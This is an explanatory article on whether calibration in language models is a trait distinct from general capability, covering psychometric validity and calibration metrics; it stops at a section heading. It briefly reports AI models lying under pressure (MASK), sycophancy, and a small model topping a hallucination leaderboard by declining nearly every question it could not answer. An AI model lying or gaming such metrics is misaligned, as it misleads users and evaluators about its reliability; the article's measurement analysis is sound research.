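# Is epistemic calibration in AI systems a separate trait from general capability?

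## What it would mean for calibration to be separate from capability

An AI model's calibration is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Developers and researchers also score language models, the systems behind chatbots, on capability, meaning how much mathematics, programming, medicine or general knowledge they get right. Researchers disagree about whether calibration scores provide any information that capability scores lack. Psychologists have long argued over a similar question, whether rationality in people is anything more than intelligence.

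Suppose two models each answer 700 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Model A gives 95 per cent confidence with every answer. Model B gives 90 per cent confidence with 600 of its answers, of which 540 are right, and 40 per cent with the other 400, of which 160 are right. A user of model B who checks only the low-confidence answers will catch 240 of the 300 errors, while a user of model A can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) describes a starker contrast, between a model that invents an answer whenever it lacks evidence and one that declines to answer. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) that counts both responses as wrong will give the two models the same score.

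An invented pair proves only that such models are conceivable. Real models might never differ in this way. "Separate" can also mean several things, so the terms need defining first.

### Calibration, honesty and truthfulness

Model B is perfectly calibrated because, among answers with the same stated confidence, the share that are right equals that confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between the two, which is zero for model B and 25 points for model A. Model A errs only towards too much confidence, so its overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) is also 25 points. A model C that gives 70 per cent confidence with all 1,000 answers and gets 700 right also has zero calibration error, but its confidence figures are useless for finding mistakes. Unlike model B, it lacks confidence discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists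 call this metacognitive sensitivity. People who speak loosely of "good calibration" often conflate calibration with confidence discrimination.

Calibration also depends on whether confidence refers to a particular response or to the model's success rate on the question. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. If a model gets a question right on six tries in ten, confidence in a particular response should be near 1 or near 0, depending on which answer came up, but confidence in the model's success on the question should be 0.6. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the match between confidence and this success rate "capability calibration". Here "capability" means the success rate on one question, which is much narrower than general ability.

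Honesty and truthfulness are different again. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the distinction in logical form. For every statement S, with the arrow read as "only if":

$$\text{Truthful: states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Honest: states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{Undeluded: believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. It also follows that a developer who gives an honest system better information makes it more truthful without touching its honesty. This is where capability gets in: truthfulness depends on knowledge, so a truthfulness score can rise simply because models know more. (A system that states nothing and believes nothing passes all three tests, which is why Evans and colleagues want usefulness measured alongside them.)

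The definition of honesty presupposes that a model has beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) address this problem by treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. If the model contradicts that answer under pressure, they count the contradiction as a lie.

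Some philosophers think this notion of honesty is too thin. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) borrow a case in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before. She has said only what she believes, yet she has been dishonest. On their account, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the speaker's cooperation. They may well be right about the concept, but the thin version has the advantage that a grader can check it by comparing two statements from the same model.

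A model that knows almost nothing can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is low enough. A model can also have sensible internal probabilities but word every answer with the same assurance. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats this gap as a failure of humility that calibration research overlooks. If calibration covers the confidence implied by wording as well as confidence given as a number, such a model is miscalibrated in its wording, the only place a user can see its confidence.

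"Epistemic virtue" is the umbrella term for calibration, honesty, resistance to flattery, openness to evidence and similar traits. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, lists competence and epistemically virtuous behaviour as separate requirements for a trustworthy system. This is a claim about what people should demand, and it leaves open whether the two vary independently in existing models.

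General capability needs a definition too, because no single test measures it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticizes AI researchers for reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities, even though the test questions may have been in a model's training data and the answer key may contain errors. Researchers usually address this by pooling many benchmarks. The general capability factor is the single dimension that explains most of the differences between models' scores on those benchmarks.

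### Three senses of "separate"

In one sense, calibration and capability are separate by definition. Capability concerns how often a model is right, and calibration concerns whether its confidence matches that rate. This sense predicts very little, because it establishes that models A and B are possible but not whether anyone will ever build them.

Calibration and capability could be statistically separate across a population of models. If so, models with equal capability scores will differ in calibration by more than chance, and those differences will persist when the test changes. For example, a model that is better calibrated on history questions than its capability would suggest should also be better calibrated than expected on medical questions. If the differences don't persist, they are quirks of particular tests.

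Calibration and capability could also be separate in the sense that they can be changed separately within one model. If so, some intervention, such as further training, a new instruction or a rule that rescales the confidence figures, should change calibration without changing capability.

The statistical claim and the claim about interventions are easy to confuse, and either can hold alone. Consider four invented models, each overconfident by the same amount at every level of confidence:

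| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| E | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| F | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| G | 80 | 85 | 5 |

Across these models, calibration is not separate from capability, because a model's accuracy determines its calibration error exactly. But an engineer can subtract 15 points from every confidence figure that model E gives, which reduces its calibration error to zero while leaving its answers and its 60 per cent accuracy unchanged. This change also breaks the pattern in the table, which held only because nobody had done this before. A correlation across models therefore partly reflects what developers have chosen to do so far.

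In the reverse case, accuracy is a poor guide to calibration across models, although nobody can improve a given model's calibration without also raising its accuracy. Suppose longer training improves both accuracy and calibration, and nothing else anyone can do to a finished model improves calibration. Suppose also that bigger models are more accurate but no better calibrated, and that size accounts for most of the differences in accuracy between models. Then a big model with little training and a small model with a lot of it can have the same accuracy but very different calibration.

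If there were no such differences in size, and longer training were still the only way to change either trait, calibration and capability would differ only by definition.

### Two names for one thing

Treating calibration and capability as separate traits risks what the American educational psychologist Truman Kelley called the "jangle" fallacy, which is assuming that two things are different because their names are different. In *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), Kelley discussed schools that compared pupils' "achievement" with their "intelligence" to find out who was underperforming. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of what the achievement tests measured was also measured by the intelligence tests. He allowed that there was a small real difference and that an occasional pupil might show it, but he called sorting a whole class by the difference between the two scores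 "a sheer absurdity".

The opposite and older error is the "jingle" fallacy, which Kelley traces to a Professor Aikins. It means taking one word for one thing when it covers several. "Honesty" may be an example in AI research. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) finds the word used both for openness about the limits of a model's knowledge and for objectivity and clarity towards users, and a model could have either without the other.

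Jangle fallacies remain common in psychology. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness", two traits that questionnaires might measure with the same item, "I finish whatever I begin". Similarly, an AI calibration leaderboard might be a capability leaderboard under another name.

### How psychologists test a claimed trait

Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so a test of either needs an argument that it measures that attribute. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what such an argument requires. They define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate to explain performance on tests. Construct validity is the extent to which a test's scores reflect that construct. They thought no single comparison could establish it, because a construct gets its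 meaning from all the regularities that involve it. They illustrate this with temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, and a column of mercury agreed with touch only roughly. The column eventually replaced touch as the standard because different observers read it alike and because it gave simpler laws.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a procedure for testing convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same trait. For calibration, a researcher might compare the confidence percentages models give with their choices about when to decline a question. If the two measures rank models in unrelated orders, then at least one of them is a poor measure of calibration, or calibration is not a single trait.

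Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not simply reproduce a measure of another trait. Campbell and Fiske required it because anyone who proposes a new trait means to distinguish it from existing ones, and should test whether those distinctions hold. A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with tests of other traits. Their classic example is a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated less with one another than with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. To check both that measures of the same trait correlate and that measures of different traits are distinct, they proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. The matrix also reveals method variance, which is differences in scores caused by how a trait is measured. For example, two questionnaires may correlate because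 some people tick "yes" to everything.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to put bounds on how much of a test's reliable variation reflects the trait it is meant to measure. They use the square of a correlation, which is the share of the differences in one score that the other can account for. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the share that reflects creativity lies between 36 and 84 per cent, though the lower bound is tentative. The same reasoning applies with calibration in place of creativity and capability in place of arithmetic knowledge.

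Incremental validity is how much a new measure improves the prediction of an outcome when added to an established one. Grit has little incremental validity for academic achievement because conscientiousness and older measures of motivation already capture most of what it could explain, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education*. For AI models, the outcome might be how often users act on a wrong answer. If capability scores already predict that as well as anything can, adding a calibration score would not improve the prediction, even if calibration is a distinct concept.

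None of these checks shows that calibration can be changed separately from capability, which takes an experiment. Cronbach and Meehl thought a retest after a deliberate intervention was more powerful than one after the ordinary passage of time. They also relayed a warning that if coaching raises a pupil's test score and improves their schoolwork, the test was measuring something real, but if only the score rises, the pupil has learned to take the test. Similarly, a model that gives better percentages after extra training on one quiz format but remains as overconfident as before in conversation would only have learned to take the quiz.

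AI evaluators have begun to adopt these standards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric that scores safety tests on whether they agree with related measures and whether they can distinguish their target from neighbouring traits, such as strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Passing is always provisional because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, researchers can show only that a trait differs from the traits they compared it with. A calibration score might be independent of capability and still measure only a habit of hedging.

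### Latent factors and noise

Much of the evidence on AI models comes in the form of latent factors. A latent factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from what several measures have in common. If the models that do well at algebra also do well at law and programming, the analyst can infer a general capability factor behind all three and estimate where each model stands on it. The statistical question is then whether calibration tests have something in common that the general factor does not explain. However, a factor is a summary of correlations, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that anyone who calls it a real dimension takes on a substantial burden of proof.

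Reliability matters just as much, because noise can look like independence. The reliability of a score is the share of the differences in it that is not measurement error. One way to estimate it is to split a test in half and see whether both halves rank the models alike. Random error weakens every correlation, by a known amount:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

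A low correlation between calibration and capability scores is weak evidence that the two traits are separate until someone has shown that the calibration score is reliable and that the models vary enough in capability. Suppose calibration and capability are the same trait, so that their true correlation is 1, but the capability score has a reliability of 0.9 and the calibration score only 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.67, which means the scores share 45 per cent of their variation. The rest is measurement error, not evidence of a separate trait. A narrow sample can also lower the correlation. If every model in a comparison is about equally capable, capability will seem unrelated to almost everything.

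### What hangs on the answer

If calibration follows capability, it improves without separate work as developers train larger models with more data and computing power. A separate calibration score would then be redundant, and a hospital choosing between two systems could compare accuracy alone. If calibration does not follow capability, that hospital could buy model A, mistakenly believing it was as good as model B. Ren and colleagues worry about a related confusion they call safetywashing, in which developers present gains in capability as evidence that a model has become safer or more honest. They distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities), and they locate the safety risk in the propensities.

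Calibration could track capability across all existing models and still be separately changeable, as in the case shown in the table. A buyer could then safely infer a model's calibration from its accuracy, as long as developers kept building models the way they do now. But a company that wanted its next model to sound more certain could add twenty points to every confidence figure, and the model's scores on accuracy benchmarks would stay the same.

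## How calibration scores are built, and how accuracy gets into them

The scores that researchers use for calibration don't all measure the same thing. Adding twenty points to every confidence figure a model gives, for example, would change some scores and not others. Most measure more than the match between confidence and accuracy. Some also depend on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and many depend on accuracy itself, so a correlation between "calibration" and capability may come partly from how the score is calculated.

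### Calibration error and overconfidence

To calculate calibration error, a researcher sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten equal ranges plus an extra group for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. For each group *b*, let $w_b$ be its share of all the answers, $p_b$ the mean confidence in it and $q_b$ the share of its answers that are right. The average gap, known in full as the expected calibration error (ECE), is then

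$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|p_b - q_b|$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b w_b\,(p_b - q_b)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the average gap, as *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) points out. Overconfidence keeps the sign of each gap, which means that too much confidence in one group can cancel out too little in another:

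$$\text{Overconfidence} = \sum_b w_b\,(p_b - q_b) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Because accuracy is part of this formula, luck affects both scores. If lucky guesses raise a model's accuracy on a test five points above its usual level, its overconfidence on that test falls by five points. Across many models, this luck produces a negative correlation between accuracy and overconfidence, unless the researcher measures the two on different questions.

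Chance also inflates calibration error when the groups are small. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 per cent confidence to 25 answers. The share it gets right will differ from 50 per cent by about 8 points on average. At 95 per cent confidence, the average difference is about 3.5 points. On a short test, a more accurate model can therefore get a lower calibration error than a less accurate one even if both are perfectly calibrated.

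### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no groups. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i*, and $z_i$ is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Here are three invented models with their scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90% | Always 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
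| K | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| L | 80% | 95% when right, 60% when wrong | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.074 |

Model L has the worst calibration error and the best Brier score. All the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence are right, a gap of 5 points, and all those it gives with 60 per cent confidence are wrong, a gap of 60 points. But anyone who noticed this pattern could use the model's confidence to find all its mistakes, which is impossible with model J or K. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a pair like J and L to argue that expected calibration error "rewards the wrong model".

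Some algebra shows why the two scores disagree. Suppose all the answers in group *b* have the same confidence. Each right answer adds $(1-p_b)^2$ to the total and each wrong one adds $p_b^2$, so the average for the group is

$$q_b(1-p_b)^2 + (1-q_b)p_b^2 = p_b^2 - 2p_bq_b + q_b = (p_b-q_b)^2 + q_b(1-q_b)$$

The last step adds and subtracts $q_b^2$. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(p_b-q_b)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\sum_b w_b\,q_b(1-q_b)}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

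The calibration term is the square of the RMS error. The refinement term is zero when every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. This is the case for model L, so its whole score of 0.074 comes from calibration. Models J and K have no calibration error, so their scores of 0.09 and 0.24 come entirely from refinement.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes the algebra one step further. With *a* for overall accuracy,

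$$\sum_b w_b\,q_b(1-q_b) = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(q_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Resolution is large when some confidence levels have a much higher success rate than others. Models A, B and C from the opening example all had 70 per cent accuracy, so each has an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model C always gave 70 per cent confidence and scores 0.21. Model B, which gave low confidence to most of its mistakes, has a resolution of 0.06 and scores 0.15. Model A, which always gave 95 per cent, has no resolution and a calibration term of 0.06, so it scores 0.27. The Brier score is a good summary of how trustworthy the confidence figures are among equally accurate models.

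The Brier score is much harder to interpret when models differ in accuracy. Neither J nor K has any calibration error or resolution, so their scores differ only in the uncertainty term, which depends only on accuracy. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give this decomposition as the reason the Brier score tracked accuracy almost perfectly across the models they compared, while RMS error barely did, and they recommend RMS error instead. Another proper scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that all proper scoring rules split in this way. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities (*Calibration in Context*, 2026). The Brier score is strictly proper because $(p_b-q_b)^2 + q_b(1-q_b)$ is smallest when $p_b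 = q_b$.

The drawback of the recommendation is that RMS error does not measure how well confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. If the developer of model L replaced all its confidence figures with a flat 80 per cent, the RMS error would fall from 0.27 to zero, but users would lose their only means of finding the mistakes. The Brier score would worsen from 0.074 to 0.16 because of that loss.

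The Brier score also has more than one version. The one above uses only the confidence in the chosen answer, and its uncertainty term peaks at 50 per cent accuracy. A model that is right a quarter of the time and gives 25 per cent confidence therefore scores 0.19, better than the 0.25 of a model that is right half the time and gives 50 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add up the squared errors over all the options. With four options, the less accurate model then scores 0.75 if it gives each of them 25 per cent. The more accurate model gets a better score, 0.67, if it spreads its remaining confidence evenly over the other three. Ren and colleagues used a version that covers all the options.

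### Constant confidence and the hard-easy effect

RMS error and expected calibration error leave out the refinement term, but accuracy can still get into them. Suppose three models give 90 per cent confidence with every answer, whatever the question:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Always 90% | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 50% | Always 90% | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 70% | Always 90% | 0.2 | 0.25 |

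The three models set their confidence in the same way, yet the most accurate has a third of the calibration error of the least accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. A model with accuracy *a* and constant confidence *q* has a calibration error of $|a-q|$ and a Brier score of $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. As long as such models are overconfident, each extra point of accuracy removes a point of calibration error. Above 90 per cent accuracy, the error would rise again because the models would be underconfident.

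Some real models come close to this. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Qwen, which put more than 99 per cent probability on its answer to 69 per cent of the English questions and 55 per cent of the Arabic ones. Of those near-certain answers, 66 per cent were right in English and 52 per cent in Arabic. Confidence was practically the same in both languages, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 14 points wider in Arabic.

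A user who trusts a 90 per cent figure from the weakest of the three models will be misled more often, so this is more than a measurement error. But it doesn't follow that the strongest model is any better at judging its own answers.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing models at equal accuracy. One of their methods keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another reweights the stronger model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's. Bringing the 70 per cent model down to 30 per cent means counting each right answer 0.43 times and each wrong one 2.33 times. Its calibration error then becomes 0.6, the same as the weaker model's, as intended.

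But matching models for accuracy can also create a difference in calibration where there was none. Models J and K are both perfectly calibrated, J at 90 per cent accuracy and K at 60 per cent. If a researcher reweights J's answers so that only 60 per cent are right, J's confidence stays at 90 per cent and J appears overconfident by 30 points. The reweighting keeps J's confidence fixed, even though J may give 90 per cent precisely because it is right 90 per cent of the time. Matching for accuracy therefore only shows how much confidence each model places in its right answers and in its wrong ones.

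The hard-easy effect falls between constant confidence and perfect calibration. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when the difficulty changes. If confidence rises by *k* points for each point of accuracy, with *k* between 0 and 1, then overconfidence falls by 1 − *k* points for each point of accuracy. The three models that always give 90 per cent are the extreme case, with *k* = 0.

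To look for the effect in language models, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. They gave eleven models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked them to guess the age of death and state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the actual probabilities from US life tables. The models' average confidence rose from 34 per cent for the one-year range to 81 per cent for the twenty-year range, while the actual probability rose from 10 to 92 per cent.

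Individual models differed a lot. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew almost one for one with difficulty, which means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, became only about 0.05 points more overconfident per point of difficulty. The two models' accuracy was within two points, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

The hard-easy effect matters for any comparison across models because the same test is harder for a weaker model. Even if a weak model and a strong one are equally overconfident on questions they find hard, the weak model will look more overconfident overall because it finds more of the questions hard. A test with several levels of difficulty, like LifeEval, at least lets a researcher estimate how much a model's confidence changes with difficulty, instead of measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy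 at only one level.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The standard score for confidence discrimination is the area under the confidence ROC curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, a researcher picks a confidence threshold and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeats this for every threshold. The area under the curve has a simple meaning:

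$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $c_{\text{right}}$ is the confidence in a randomly chosen right answer and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. Models J and K score 0.5, no better than chance, and model L scores a perfect 1. Model B from the opening example scores 0.79. Adding twenty points to every confidence leaves this score unchanged, provided none would exceed 100 per cent. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of someone who has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration because they report 100 per cent confidence when right and 99 per cent when wrong.

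AUROC doesn't contain accuracy in its formula, but the two are linked through the evidence behind each answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, describes the link for tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Each review produces an internal signal, which varies randomly around one average for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). A researcher estimates it as

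$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model answers "positive" to positive reviews, the false-alarm rate is how often it answers "positive" to negative ones, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An ideal observer answers according to which side of the midpoint the signal falls on, and its confidence grows with the distance from the midpoint. Such an observer, with no bias towards either answer, would get these results:

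| *d′* | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The observer makes perfect use of its evidence in every row. When the evidence is weak, many of its right answers are lucky and look like its mistakes. With stronger evidence, its mistakes fall almost entirely near the midpoint, where confidence is low. A higher AUROC may therefore mean only that the task is easier for the model. Servajean and Servajean found that AUROC closely followed *d′* in their tests.

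### Meta-d′ and its limits

Psychologists devised meta-*d′* to correct for this. It is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the researcher actually recorded. Dividing it by the real *d′* gives a measure of efficiency:

$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Suppose a model answers with a *d′* of 2, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer's would with a *d′* of 1. Its AUROC is then 0.66 and the ratio of the second *d′* to the first is 0.5, so its confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers.

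Even in people the correction is imperfect. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing experimental data. Meta-*d′* and AUROC both rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest version of a task. The ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, which suggests that it slightly overcorrects. Its retest reliability across days was only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. By the formula for measurement error given earlier, noise of that size would hide much of any real correlation. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also finds that the ratio depends somewhat on task performance, though much less than the difference between meta-*d′* and *d′* does.

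Most questions people ask language models are open-ended, and the method doesn't work for them. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't have two possible answers, so the trials can't be divided into one type for counting hits and another for counting false alarms. A researcher can try treating "right" and "wrong" as the two types of stimulus. But then *d′* and meta-*d′* both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and Cacioli shows that their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. Servajean and Servajean are a little more permissive, noting that this relabelling is possible but may violate the method's assumptions. They advise caution about comparisons when the method doesn't apply and accuracy varies.

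### Confidence as information

For open questions Cacioli turns to a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, which counts how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits. If the probability of being right is *x*, the entropy is

$$h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

It is 1 bit at *x* = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. Normalized metacognitive information is the share of the entropy that confidence removes:

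$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Dayan calculates the numerator for a person who judged which way a faint pattern tilted and was right on 855 of 998 trials. The uncertainty about whether a given judgement was right, measured as entropy, was 0.593 bits. Of the 420 high-confidence judgements, 415 were right, an entropy of 0.093 bits. Of the 578 low-confidence ones, 440 were right, an entropy of 0.793 bits. When these two entropies are weighted by how often each confidence level occurred, knowing the confidence level reduces the uncertainty by about 0.094 bits, or 16 per cent of the total.

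This measure works for any type of question, but it ignores what the confidence figures mean. A model that gave 60 per cent when right and 95 per cent when wrong would get the same perfect score as model L. Dividing by the entropy also doesn't fully remove accuracy's influence, since an ideal observer with better evidence has more informative confidence. Dayan's other version divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same *d′* would provide, but that again requires a two-choice task. The choice of divisor changes the result a great deal. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, confidence carries 0.14 bits, which is 2.5 times what the ideal observer would provide but only 16 per cent of the entropy.

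No formula cleanly separates confidence from knowledge, partly because recognizing a mistake takes some knowledge of the subject. If a model knew which of its answers to two-choice questions were wrong, it could switch them and be right every time. On an open question, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, so a model like L is at least possible.

### Hallucination rate and abstention

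Other tests don't ask for confidence at all and instead let the model decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to models and told them that declining was better than a wrong answer. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, then

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Index} = 100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

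A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. The rate leaves correct answers out of the calculation, which seems to make it independent of accuracy but also means that a model gets no credit for them. Suppose model M answers 10 of 1,000 questions, gets 5 right and declines the rest. Model N gets 600 right and 150 wrong, and declines 250. Model M's hallucination rate is 0.5 per cent and model N's is 37.5 per cent, although model M is nearly useless. Model N could even lower its rate to 30 per cent by withholding 100 of its correct answers, because they would count as abstentions.

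This has happened on the public leaderboard. A September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. The formula implies that this model declined, or answered only in part, about 99 per cent of the questions it didn't get right.

This strategy works less well on the index. Model M scores 0 and model N scores 45, and withholding the 100 correct answers would lower model N's score by ten points. Still, a model that declined every question would also score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison. By the September version, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 44. The index also depends heavily on accuracy. For a model that answers every question, with each answer either right or wrong, the index equals twice the accuracy percentage, minus 100, so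 it adds no information about calibration.

An abstention gives less information than a confidence figure. The index adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Declining therefore shows, at best, that the model's confidence was below some threshold, and a cautious model may decline as often as an ignorant one.

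### Where the confidence figure comes from

A calibration score depends on both the model and the method used to extract its confidence. One method is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. These are often well calibrated for multiple-choice questions, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), but they aren't available for most commercial models. For longer answers, Cacioli averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and acknowledges that the result partly reflects how fluent the wording is. Written reasoning also distorts token probabilities. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of "C" as its final answer is weak evidence of whether C is right.

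Researchers can also ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage. But models round these figures, as people do. On LifeEval, 91 per cent of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61 per cent from models that reason first. Heavy rounding gives many right and wrong answers the same confidence, which makes discrimination look worse.

A slower method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement had about twice the resolution of stated percentages and the best Brier score, but took roughly ten times as much computation. However, a model that repeats the same mistake every time will appear certain.

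These sources differ in more than how noisily they measure one underlying confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that, even for identical answers, whether token probabilities or stated percentages look better can depend on how the researcher sets up the comparison. A good score also may not reflect any judgement of the answer. In a simulation with 100,000 questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that an estimator based only on how hard the question is can do well on both calibration and discrimination.

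### What each score rewards

The ways in which accuracy enters differ from score to score:

| Score | What it rewards | How it depends on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Confidence that matches the success rate at each level | Falls as accuracy rises if confidence is too high and responds too little |
| RMS calibration error | The same, with extra weight on large gaps | Same as for expected calibration error |
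| Overconfidence (closest to zero is best) | Average confidence equal to average accuracy | Accuracy is part of the formula, with a minus sign |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | Strongly, through the refinement term |
| AUROC | Higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones | Tends to rise as the task gets easier |
| Meta-*d′* | The same, on the scale of *d′* | Rises strongly as the task gets easier |
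| Meta-*d′* / *d′* | Full use of the available evidence | Weakly in two-choice tasks; not meaningful for open questions |
| Normalized metacognitive information | Confidence that reveals which answers are right, in either direction | Partly corrected, but better evidence can still raise it |
| Hallucination rate | Declining instead of giving a wrong answer | Not directly, but near-total abstention wins |
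| Correct-minus-incorrect index | Knowledge, and declining when a wrong answer is likely | Strongly; entirely if the model always gives a right or wrong answer |

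## Rationality and intelligence in people

Ability also affects scores on tests of rationality in people. Someone who avoids a reasoning trap may be careful by temperament, or may just be good at arithmetic. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether such tests measure anything that intelligence tests don't, and have drawn opposite conclusions from rather similar data. Their dispute is the nearest precedent for the one about calibration in AI systems.

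### What people can do and what they are inclined to do

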